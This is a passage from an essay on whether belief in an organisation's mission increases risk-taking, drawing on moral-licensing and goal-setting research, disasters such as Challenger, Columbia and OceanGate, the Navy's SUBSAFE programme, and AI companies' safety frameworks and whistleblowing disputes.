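Another difference is how closely the work was related to the cause. The eyewear company's phone script mentioned the free glasses, so each call publicised them, whereas typing out old German did nothing for children's education. Ong and colleagues provide some evidence that such a connection matters. They asked 240 Mechanical Turk workers to read about either Amazon's environmental and charitable work or its success as a retailer. Each worker also read either a researcher's account of discoveries that depended on Mechanical Turk workers or a worker's account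 of the benefits of the extra income. Ong and colleagues then asked how much of a possible $50 bonus each worker would give to a housing charity.

Among those who had read the researcher's story, information about Amazon's good works raised the average gift from $11.26 to $16.29. Among those who had read about extra income, it lowered the average from $13.83 to $11.40, though this could be due to chance. Ong and colleagues combined this experiment with two surveys of employees. Working for a responsible organisation correlated with helpful behaviour at +0.13 among people who found their work meaningful and at −0.08 among those who did not. Correlations this small account for less than 2% of the differences in helpful behaviour between people, and the negative one is barely distinguishable from zero.

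The experiments measured generosity and helpfulness, so it is only a prediction that misconduct would follow the same pattern. If it does, moral licensing should be least likely among researchers who see their work as protecting humanity, and more likely among people at the same company who see theirs as just a job.

Staff who don't believe in the cause may behave worse than if they had never heard of it. Before their field experiment, Burbano and Chiles asked roughly 200 full-time American employees to imagine doing the eyewear job. Compared with people who hadn't read about the free glasses, those who had read about them and agreed that the employer was doing good said they would be less likely to lie about their calls, while those who disagreed said they would be more likely to. But the question about the employer came last, so people who had just admitted they would lie may have judged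 the employer harshly to excuse themselves.

Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes two related findings. Lea Cassar and Stephan Meier found that employees were more impressed by a company that simply gave to charity than by one that did so after market research had shown a business benefit. Sam Yam and colleagues found that employees who helped out at work because the company pressured them to felt entitled and later behaved worse. A manager who demands weekend work for humanity's sake may make employees feel similarly entitled, even if they share the mission.

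### How well licensing survives repetition

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) gave moral licensing respectable support. It combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and estimated an effect of d = 0.31, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the effect is that large, there is about a 59% chance that a random person who has just done something good will behave worse than a random person who hasn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

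Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers or journals left disappointing results unpublished. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* used two statistical methods to correct for this bias. One reduced the effect to −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the other reduced it to 0.18.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by repeating earlier experiments. A class of doctoral students drew studies at random from the literature, published their plans in advance and recruited two and a half times as many people as the original researchers had. Nearly three-quarters of the 25 original findings had shown licensing. When retested, only two did, one of them marginally, while five showed consistency and 18 showed no clear effect.

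Those experiments were entirely online, and even the larger samples could have missed small effects. But they make it hard to believe that licensing is a general law of behaviour. The clearest positive result is relevant to employers with a mission because it involved people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose. They reported less of that money as taxable income.

Moral licensing may depend on an audience. In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments, with 21,770 participants in total. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect was 0.51 when somebody was watching and −0.01 when nobody was. This fits the idea that a good deed works as a credential, since credentials are useful mainly in front of other people, but it does not fit List and Momeni's result, because their workers had good reason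 to think they were unobserved. At an AI company, a researcher known for caution might find it easier than a newcomer to propose a risky shortcut in a launch meeting, because colleagues would assume she had good reasons.

### Lying for the company

Both field experiments measured cheating that cost the employer money. An employee has little reason to cheat a company she believes in, but she may be tempted to deceive outsiders on its behalf. Management researchers call this unethical pro-organisational behaviour. Examples include hiding a product's faults from customers and exaggerating its merits to a regulator.

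Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell surveyed American workers for *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company* (2010), asking how strongly they identified with their employer and whether they would do things such as misrepresent the truth to make the company look good. Strong identification went with greater willingness only among people who also believed firmly in returning favours. The surveys recorded what people said they would do and did not measure their actual behaviour.

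This complicates the encouraging result from Burbano and Chiles. Shared values that make an engineer honest with her employer could also make her protective of it. She might never claim to have run a test she had skipped, but still leave an alarming result out of a report to the government because publishing it would help a less careful rival. An experiment that measures only shirking would not detect that omission.

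### How targets narrow attention

Managers often turn a broad mission into specific targets, as NASA's did with the moon landing. Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues warned in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) that specific, difficult targets can make people neglect everything else, take greater risks and lie about their results. One of their examples was the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to develop quickly, with a weight under 2,000 pounds and a price under $2,000. The car met these targets, but its fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision.

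*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), by Maurice Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Bambi Douma, reports the best-known experiment on goals and lying. Students made words from sets of letters over several rounds. The experimenters told some to do their best and gave others a specific target, with or without a cash reward for reaching it. The students then marked their own work, believing that nobody could trace it to them, and the experimenters compared their claims with their actual answers.

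Students who missed a target were more likely to overstate their results than those who were just doing their best, even when no money was at stake. Those who narrowly missed the target were especially likely to do so. A safety team one test away from completing its release checklist may therefore need closer checking than a team that is weeks behind.

Targets can also make a bad gamble attractive. Suppose a team must reach a benchmark score of 90. A careful method will certainly produce 88, while a hasty one has an even chance of producing 92 or 70, for an average of 81. A manager who cares only about the target will choose the hasty method despite its lower average, because the careful one is certain to miss. In a 2009 paper on negotiations and gambles, Richard Larrick, Chip Heath and George Wu found that people with specific, challenging goals took more risk than people told to do their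 best.

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed much of the theory of goal-setting, replied to *Goals Gone Wild* in the same year. They criticised the paper for relying on anecdotes and neglecting decades of research in which difficult goals improved performance. They are right that the Pinto proves little, since Ford might have built a dangerous car without numerical targets. But goals improve performance partly by directing attention, which can also lead people to neglect whatever the goal leaves out. The danger therefore depends on what is left out, and targets such as benchmark scores and release dates leave out safety.

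### An experiment with engineers

Most of the people in these experiments were students or gig workers doing small tasks that endangered nobody. List and Momeni doubt how far their results apply to permanent employees, who have reputations to protect and more reason to identify with their employer. A 20-minute job also cannot reproduce the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually get used to breaking a safety rule.

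A better experiment would hire professional software engineers at their normal rates for two days to review a security tool and decide whether to release it. Half, chosen at random, would learn that hospitals were waiting to use the tool, which would have to be true. The other half would do the same work without learning this. Half of each group would also get a target, such as clearing eight of the tool's ten components by the second evening, while the rest would do their best.

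The experimenters would plant a fault that the standard checklist did not cover but that left traces in the test results. To put someone else at risk, they would set aside $200 for a stranger, who would lose it if an engineer approved the faulty tool and a random draw then triggered the fault. They would record separately whether each engineer skipped checks, investigated the odd results, reported them and approved the release. Each engineer would also estimate the chance of failure before deciding.

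If 30% of engineers who hadn't heard about the hospitals approved the faulty tool, and the cause raised that to 40%, an experiment with 712 engineers would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same experiment could also test the target's effect, if it was equally large. Testing whether the cause was more dangerous when combined with a target would take about four times as many people, which may be one reason researchers prefer gig workers.

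The engineers' estimates would help distinguish two ways a mission could increase risk. If engineers who knew about the hospitals approved the faulty tool more often because they thought it was safer, the cause had distorted their judgement of the danger. If they gave the same estimates as everyone else and still approved it more often, they had accepted more danger to a stranger for the sake of the hospitals. Better testing might correct the first problem, but the second would remain even if every engineer knew the exact risk.

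## Missions and risk in earlier technology programmes

No researcher has run that experiment on a programme where people could die. The closest evidence comes from official inquiries and from people who were there, and it sometimes shows whether believers in a mission misjudged a danger or knowingly accepted it. Money, deadlines and rank also influenced most of these programmes, so how much the mission contributed is a matter of judgement.

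### The Manhattan Project after the German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, attracted many scientists who feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Britain, was one of them. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005) reproduces part of a 1985 article in which Rotblat explained how he had justified the work to himself. He reasoned that the Allies needed a bomb only to threaten retaliation if Germany used one. He never envisaged using it, "not even against the Germans". This early version of the argument for taking part depended on Germany still trying to build a bomb.

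Rotblat's doubts grew in March 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had given up, and Rotblat asked to leave. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, a longer extract from the same article, gives the reasons he heard from scientists who stayed:

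- Most often, they were curious. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought that any debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.
- Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. They put off the debate until peacetime.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers.

Rotblat thought even these scientists were a minority. He wrote that most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

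Some Manhattan Project scientists were driven by curiosity and others by a wish to end the war. Both groups meant to deal with the moral question of the bomb later, but by then it would exist and they would have less say over it. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because of the German threat, but that threat does not explain why they stayed. Defeating Japan was also a serious purpose, and the American government had never promised to build the bomb only as a deterrent, so it is not clear that the project drifted from its mission. Groves and Rotblat had been working on the same weapon for different reasons, and while Germany seemed close to a bomb, they did not need to decide which reason should guide the project.

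Military secrecy also made it harder for scientists to reconsider their work together. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat refuted it and the chief conceded that it was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed on a cover story about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. Colleagues who had also joined because of Germany therefore did not learn that one of them had left because that reason no longer applied.

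Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Others may also have left on moral grounds and given a false reason, as he had to. Rotblat was writing 40 years later, so his ranking of his colleagues' motives rests on memory rather than a survey. His account still suggests that anyone who builds something dangerous because of a rival should decide at the start what news about the rival would be a reason to stop, and who will look for it.

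### How damaged seals became normal

After the moon landings that Carton studied, NASA turned to the space shuttle, which it promised would make trips to orbit routine. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint.

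NASA had known for years that gas was damaging the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which compares Challenger with a later shuttle accident, describes how the agency came to accept this:

1. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings. When engineers first found some, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and the shuttle flew again.
2. Later erosion then seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as they now expected.
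3. Each case of worse damage that did not destroy a shuttle widened the range they considered acceptable. The board compares this range to "an elastic waistband".
4. Managers downgraded the official rating of the danger because each joint had a second ring as a backup. In the month before the accident they closed the problem in NASA's tracking system.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance, and according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, her 1996 book popularised the term. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that the warnings were easy to misread. A flight with little or no damage often followed one with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. In January 1985, after three nights of record cold on the launch pad, gas got past the first ring in a joint and reached the second. Engineers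 wanted data on how cold affected the rings, but the work had low priority because such weather seemed unlikely to return.

The shuttle's run of successes was also weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th launch. If the chance of losing a shuttle had been one in 25 on every flight, NASA would have had a 38% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

The following January was cold again. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F (12°C). Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then met privately, and a senior vice-president told them to put on their "management hat". They voted without the engineers and reversed the recommendation. The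 engineers had been expected to show that the launch was unsafe, a reversal of the normal burden of proof, and nobody had run the tests that could have shown it.

Vaughan began her research expecting to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She told Times Higher Education that she changed her mind about halfway through a year spent on some 5,000 pages of testimony. The apparent violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". The rules allowed managers to accept a known fault if they analysed it and recorded their reasons, and they had done this repeatedly. Staff believed that because they had followed every rule, they had done everything possible to make the flight safe.

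If Vaughan is right, an organisation can't detect this kind of failure by checking whether people followed its procedures. But she may infer too much from the paperwork, since a signed review form is good evidence that a manager followed the rules but doesn't reliably show what the manager privately believed. Several Thiokol engineers still thought the launch was dangerous when their managers approved it.

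### Columbia's schedule, self-image and silent engineers

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth two weeks later, killing its crew of seven. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights for which NASA had clear images. Managers treated the foam loss as a maintenance problem because technicians already had to replace damaged heat-shield tiles after every flight.

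The shuttle programme was under heavy schedule pressure. NASA's leaders wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and staff worked evenings and weekends to meet that date. After a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers set a deadline for correcting the problem, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing that flight, was also due to help manage the next launch, which a long investigation of the foam could have delayed.

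Yet NASA did stop flying, sometimes for months, when it found faults it rated as a threat to the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. Its managers had the same mission and similar deadlines in those cases. They seem to have misjudged the danger from foam strikes rather than knowingly accepted a high risk of losing a crew. The schedule mattered because it left little time to re-examine problems they had already rated as minor.

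Engineers who suspected serious damage wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through "proper channels". They then asked the engineers to show a "mandatory need" for pictures, although the engineers needed the pictures to assess the damage. Meanwhile, the engineers relied on a computer model for an impact 400 times outside its validated range.

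When Ham asked whether anyone had more to say, the engineers kept quiet. They had no firm numbers, and she had already said that foam was not a safety problem. NASA's safety representatives attended the meetings but "simply listened and concurred".

The board also blamed NASA's view of itself. An earlier inquiry had criticised the "can-do" attitude that survived from the moon landings, and the board found it again in 2003. NASA's leaders believed that everyone felt free to speak up. They also took the reforms made after Challenger as proof that the system was safe, although budget cuts had since undone several. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* call NASA's achievements "a source of pride and inspiration without equal". People who work for such an organisation may find it hard to believe it has become careless.

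But the board also thought that NASA had too little sense of mission. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board's list of organisational causes, including tight resources, schedule pressure and the "lack of agreed national vision for human space flight". NASA had long been without a single clear goal like Kennedy's, and by the 1990s politicians were judging it largely by how far it cut costs and kept to schedule. Budgets, deadlines and hierarchy therefore explain most of both accidents, and the mission contributed mainly because earlier successes had made NASA confident.

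The board's conclusions support Vaughan's theory less than they appear to, because she largely wrote the chapter comparing the accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The downgraded ratings and refused requests don't depend on anyone's interpretation, since they are in NASA's own records.

### A defence of growth at Facebook

Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president at Facebook, defended the company's growth even if it led to deaths, whereas NASA's managers had thought that nobody would die. He did so in an internal memo called "The Ugly", posted on 18 June 2016. The Next Web's *Top Facebook exec defended data collection in leaked 2016 memo* (2018) prints the memo in full and reports that Bosworth posted it a day after a man in Chicago was shot dead while streaming on Facebook Live.

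Facebook's mission at the time was to make the world more open and connected. Bosworth wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death, through exposure to bullies or in a terrorist attack "coordinated on our tools". Facebook would carry on, he wrote, because its staff believed in connection so deeply that anything that increased it was "*de facto* good". He concluded that this justified all the company's work on growth, including its "questionable contact importing practices", the wording it used to keep people searchable, and whatever it might one day have to do in China.

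Bosworth treated every new connection as good by definition, so no number of deaths could count against it. Weighing the benefits of connection against the deaths would have meant estimating both, and might have shown that a particular feature did more harm than good. Bosworth also wrote that connection was perhaps the only area where the company's metrics told "the true story". Targets can narrow people's attention, but Bosworth had noticed the harms that Facebook's metrics left out and still defended pursuing growth in connections.

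BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018, and Bosworth disowned it the same day. He said that he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it, and that he had wanted to start a debate (Ortutay, 2018, *Facebook exec disavows his own his provocative memo*). In a statement published in BuzzFeed News' *Zuckerberg Says He Strongly Disagrees With "The Ugly" Memo*, Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with the memo and had "never believed the ends justify the means". He added that connecting people was not enough by itself, and that Facebook had changed its mission the year before to include bringing people closer together.

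A former employee supported part of this account, calling the memo one of Bosworth's least popular posts. But Bosworth was describing methods that Facebook already used, and he told colleagues that the company would be less than half its size without them. His description of the methods could be accurate even if he rejected the justification for them. Zuckerberg also conceded in his statement that something was missing from the old mission.

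The memo is good evidence that a senior executive could use a mission to defend fatal side effects, but much weaker evidence that the mission caused Facebook's growth tactics. Bosworth dismissed the share price as a motive with a "(ha!)", but Facebook sold advertising, so more users also meant more money. A company that cared only about profit would also have had reason to import the same contacts.

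### OceanGate and the "explorer mindset"

OceanGate, an American company, took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan. On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and four others. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) calls the deaths preventable.

OceanGate said its purpose was to open up the deep ocean through innovation. At a ceremony for the first Titan hull in 2018, Rush told shareholders that the future of exploration "now rests with private enterprises". The company called its passengers "mission specialists", NASA's name for some of its astronauts, and by 2022 was charging them $250,000 each. According to Courthouse News, the Coast Guard found that OceanGate used the term to avoid the rules for small passenger vessels.

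Most deep-diving submersibles have a spherical hull made of steel or titanium. Titan had a carbon-fibre cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. Builders usually ask an independent classification society to check a vessel against published standards. Rush refused, claiming that these societies impeded innovation. He was partly right, because no standard existed for a hull like Titan's. But without a standard, the hull needed more testing. Titan's second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to the wreck of the Titanic at about 3,800 metres.

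Rush received several warnings. In January 2018 David Lochridge, his director of marine operations, inspected the first hull and wrote a highly critical report. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan* recounts that Rush told him at a two-hour meeting that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired Lochridge shortly afterwards. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety regulator, and the Coast Guard considers the lack of a timely investigation into his complaint a missed chance to intervene. In March 2018 the Marine Technology Society also warned Rush that his approach could end in catastrophe.

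In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot heard cracking sounds like gunshots during a deep test dive and told Rush that part of the hull might be breaking down. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve a trip to the Titanic. A few weeks later another pilot found a crack about four feet long. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again in three weeks. OceanGate cancelled the season, publicly blaming the loss of its support ship, and fired the director of engineering in July.

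The company then built a second hull, again from carbon fibre. Passengers heard a loud bang as the submersible surfaced from a dive in July 2022. A contractor passed on their concerns, along with her own about the navigation system, and an OceanGate director told her, "you don't have an explorer mindset". The company sent her home before her contract ended. Sensors recorded a change in the hull after the July dive, but OceanGate kept using it.

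Mission language had a more direct effect at OceanGate than at NASA, where managers had asked worried engineers for better numbers. OceanGate's managers treated an objection as a sign that the objector did not belong. Anyone who heard what had happened to Lochridge or the contractor could conclude that saying nothing was safer.

Rush seems to have believed that Titan was safe. He told Lochridge that he had no desire to die and that diving in it would be "one of the safest things I will ever do", according to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*. He then piloted it himself, which was strong evidence of his sincerity but no evidence that the hull was strong. His passengers had less information than he did. They signed a waiver stating that Titan had made fewer than 90 dives, a figure that included 49 by the scrapped first hull.

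Rush's idea of himself as an innovator explains the choice of carbon fibre better than the goal of exploring the deep ocean does. He said in 2022 that "the more stuff you’ve broken, the more innovative you’ve been". After the first hull failed, the director of engineering suggested making one of the next submersibles from titanium. It could have visited the same wreck, but his superior turned him down because Rush would consider only carbon fibre.

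Money and power explain much of the rest. OceanGate had spent its customers' deposits and could not refund them, so it had to keep diving, and by 2023 it was asking employees to go without pay for a time. Rush was chief executive, chief pilot and, in practice, safety officer. He also controlled what the board heard. One director, a retired Coast Guard admiral, considered Rush a pioneer and a hero, and could not recall any director dissenting at a meeting. The mission may have done the most damage by making the directors admire Rush too much to question him.

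In its 2026 *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada similarly found that power dynamics and social and psychological factors had hindered OceanGate's management of risk. It also found that the company's structure and staffing were part of the problem.

### The Navy's narrower purpose

On 10 April 1963 the US Navy submarine Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thinks one or more brazed pipe joints probably failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel, and found 14% substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints on the submarine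 were substandard.

Two months later the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. Its purpose is to provide "maximum reasonable assurance of watertight integrity and recovery capability". The submarine should keep water out and, if some gets in, still be able to surface. Sullivan stressed that the programme covers nothing else. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and reactors, and SUBSAFE does not cover whether a submarine can carry out its military mission.

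Three separate groups share the work. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule and must meet the safety requirements. Technical authorities, who are named experts in particular fields, set the standards and decide whether to allow exceptions, so a programme manager who is running late cannot relax a standard to catch up. A safety office audits everyone.

The Navy certifies a submarine only if there are signed records of the materials, the work and the tests, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The table compares this programme with the other two that carried people.

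| | Space shuttle before its accidents | OceanGate | SUBSAFE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could accept a departure from the design | Programme managers, relying on their own engineers' analysis | Rush | Technical experts outside programme management |
| Position of the safety staff | Dependent on the programme they supervised | No designated safety director | A separate office with its own auditors |
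| What happened when evidence was missing | Worried engineers had to prove the danger | Rush relied on sensors to warn him during a dive | The submarine did not receive its certificate |

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, an average of one every three years. Since then it has lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines and only one uncertified one, the Scorpion in 1968. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13 in the 40 years before Sullivan's testimony. Not all of the improvement is due to SUBSAFE, because the earlier average includes some very primitive submarines.

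Normalisation of deviance also affected SUBSAFE's staff. In the mid-1980s a Navy review found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. But the Navy had ordered an evaluation in 1984 without another sinking to prompt it, and it made the safety office independent the following year.

SUBSAFE also works hard to remind staff of past failures. Every year, they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, told WHRO (2023) that SUBSAFE's success is now one of its biggest problems, because people who have never seen an accident find it hard to believe one could happen. By contrast, the stories passed down to NASA staff were mostly about successes.

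In December 2002, the month before Columbia's final launch, NASA noted in a study that the Navy had a separate organisation to check compliance independently of programme managers (NASA, 2002). The study listed this model among the opportunities for NASA to consider.

The Navy also has a grand mission, since its submarines exist partly to deter nuclear war. But the people who judge whether a hull is watertight do not have to consider that mission when they decide. Under a similar rule, the company in the invented case of the hacking model would have to wait until its testers knew that the safeguards worked, however many hospitals the model might help.

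An AI company would find the rest of SUBSAFE harder to copy. Navy engineers know what a sound pipe joint is and can test one with ultrasound, but nobody has an equally reliable test of whether a model's safeguards will stop a determined criminal. An AI company that delays a release for certification can also lose customers to a competitor, a risk the Navy doesn't face.

### The trouble with famous disasters

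None of these histories can show how often a mission leads to disaster. The Columbia investigators cite Barry Turner, who studied 85 accidents and disasters and found that each followed a long period in which people ignored or misread warnings. Turner's sample contained no projects that ended well, so his finding does not establish that ignoring or misreading warnings causes disasters.

In a hypothetical set of 200 ambitious programmes, a manager overrules an engineer's warning at least once in every programme, and staff believe in an inspiring mission in 160. If the mission makes no difference to safety and five programmes end in disaster, investigators would find an overruled warning in all five and, on average, an inspiring mission in four. Both would look like causes, although they would be just as common in the 195 programmes that did not fail.

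Fame makes the bias worse. The loss of a shuttle with a schoolteacher aboard, or of a submersible bound for the Titanic, attracts far more attention than a warehouse fire, partly because of the mission. A writer who picks famous disasters is therefore likely to end up with programmes that had inspiring missions. Investigators can also compel witnesses to testify after an accident, so remarks like the one about an explorer mindset become public, while similar remarks at companies whose vessels came home safely stay private. SUBSAFE is subject to the opposite bias, because people study it for its success.

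Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The Columbia investigators objected that people playing Russian roulette know they may be about to die, whereas NASA's staff had judged each launch to be safe.

Comparisons within one organisation or industry are less vulnerable to these biases. NASA grounded the shuttle for a cracked fuel duct but not for foam, though its mission was the same both times. The Navy changed its rules in 1963 while its purpose stayed the same. The Coast Guard attributes the strong safety record of commercial submersibles before Titan partly to the deep-sea protocols that OceanGate avoided. In each comparison, the safer course differed from the more dangerous one in how people rated a risk or who had to approve it, not in how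 inspiring the mission was.

A fairer test would start with every programme of a certain kind, such as all crewed submersibles, and record each one's mission before anyone knew how it would end. Disasters are too rare for this to work well. If an inspiring mission doubled the chance of a fatal accident from 2% to 4%, researchers would need more than 1,100 programmes with such a mission, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. They would do better to count more frequent events, such as managers overruling a safety objection or postponing a launch because of one.

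## Missions in disputes over safety culture

AI companies do not publish how often managers overrule safety objections. Outsiders usually learn of a case only when the person who objected resigns or loses their job. By then the two sides disagree about what happened, and often both claim to be serving the mission. Safety specialists look instead at how an organisation handles bad news, which is easier to check than what its leaders believe.

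### Four tests of a safety culture

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, argued in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) that an organisation learns about its dangers only if people report them, and that people report dangers, including their own mistakes, only if they expect fair treatment. NASA runs a reporting system of this kind for American aviation. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually escapes the penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Reason also opposed a complete amnesty, because staff would lose faith in a system that excused recklessness.

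A low number of near-miss reports can be a bad sign. If two laboratories each have 50 near misses a year, but staff report 40 at one and 5 at the other, the second will look safer to anyone who only counts reports.

Another test is who has the authority to stop work. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord that halts it if nobody fixes the problem in time. A right to complain is worth much less if the release goes ahead while managers consider the complaint. Specialists also ask whether anyone independent reviews the decision, as the Navy's safety office does for submarines. They also look at what an organisation changes after an incident, especially one that hurt nobody. NASA, for example, responded to its early damaged seals by widening the range of damage it would accept.

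A stated commitment to safety doesn't show that an organisation passes any of these tests. NASA's leaders believed that everyone felt free to speak up, while their engineers stayed silent in a meeting about Columbia.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' promises comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how they manage risk. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%.

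Three of the criteria concern culture.

| Criterion | High scores | Text that earned them | Low scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone set by leaders | 50%: Anthropic, Amazon, G42, xAI | Statements that the company takes the risks seriously | 10%: Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Risk culture in daily work | 75%: NVIDIA | Interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and regular safety drills | 10% or less: eight of the 12 companies |
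| Freedom to speak up | 90%: Anthropic, G42 | Anonymous reporting of breaches; Anthropic also promises protection from retaliation | 25%: OpenAI |

xAI's results show how little tone can reveal. It earned 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", but it scored 5% for the measures it would take to reduce risk, the lowest of all 12 companies. It also released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results.

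OpenAI lost marks because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they gave no credit for a separate policy OpenAI published in 2024, which prohibits retaliation. They acknowledge that a company with good practices but sparse documents can score lower than one that does little but documents it well. They also disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework.

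The frameworks were weaker on independent review. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic promised outside reviews roughly once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". If Diane Vaughan is right that NASA's managers followed their rules before the Challenger launch, the decision to launch could have passed such a review. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

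These scores do not cover version 3 of Anthropic's policy. They are useful mainly for showing what each company had put in writing when its staff began to object.

### Leike, the exit agreements and the "right to warn"

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained about its safety culture as well as the chips his team had not received. He wrote that OpenAI was carrying an enormous responsibility on behalf of humanity, and urged his former colleagues to act with the seriousness this required. In effect, he was criticising OpenAI for failing its own mission.

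Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also invoked the mission in their reply, which Brockman posted and *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims* reproduces. They thanked Leike and said he would "continue to contribute to the mission from outside". They pointed out that OpenAI had called for international governance of AGI before this was popular, and had helped to pioneer tests for catastrophic risks. Both points were relevant to OpenAI's record, but neither addressed Leike's complaint about how the company had divided its computing power.

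The same week, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that they had signed. People who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign, although he said his shares were worth about 85% of his family's wealth.

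Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company released former employees from the agreements. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. A signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. But whatever he knew, the agreements failed the first test because former employees could lose their shares if they reported a danger. The agreements also distorted the public record, since outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

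Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. A co-founder wrote in 2024 that using them routinely conflicted with the company's mission and that the company was removing them. Anthropic later promised in its scaling policy not to use such clauses to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Stelling and colleagues counted this promise towards Anthropic's 90% score. In this case, people appealed to the mission to get a specific change that outsiders could check.

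In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They wanted to report concerns to boards, regulators and the public without retaliation, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Internal Revolt Over Safety and Transparency*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the employees came from legal activity. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and asked for the right to go public only where no adequate internal process existed.

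Sherwood News noted that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline. Its journalist expected readers to interpret the letter according to their existing views. Those who feared AI would see insiders taking the danger seriously, and sceptics would see another warning without compelling evidence. The letter's request did not depend on who was right, because even a company confident that its critics are mistaken needs a way to find out if they are not.

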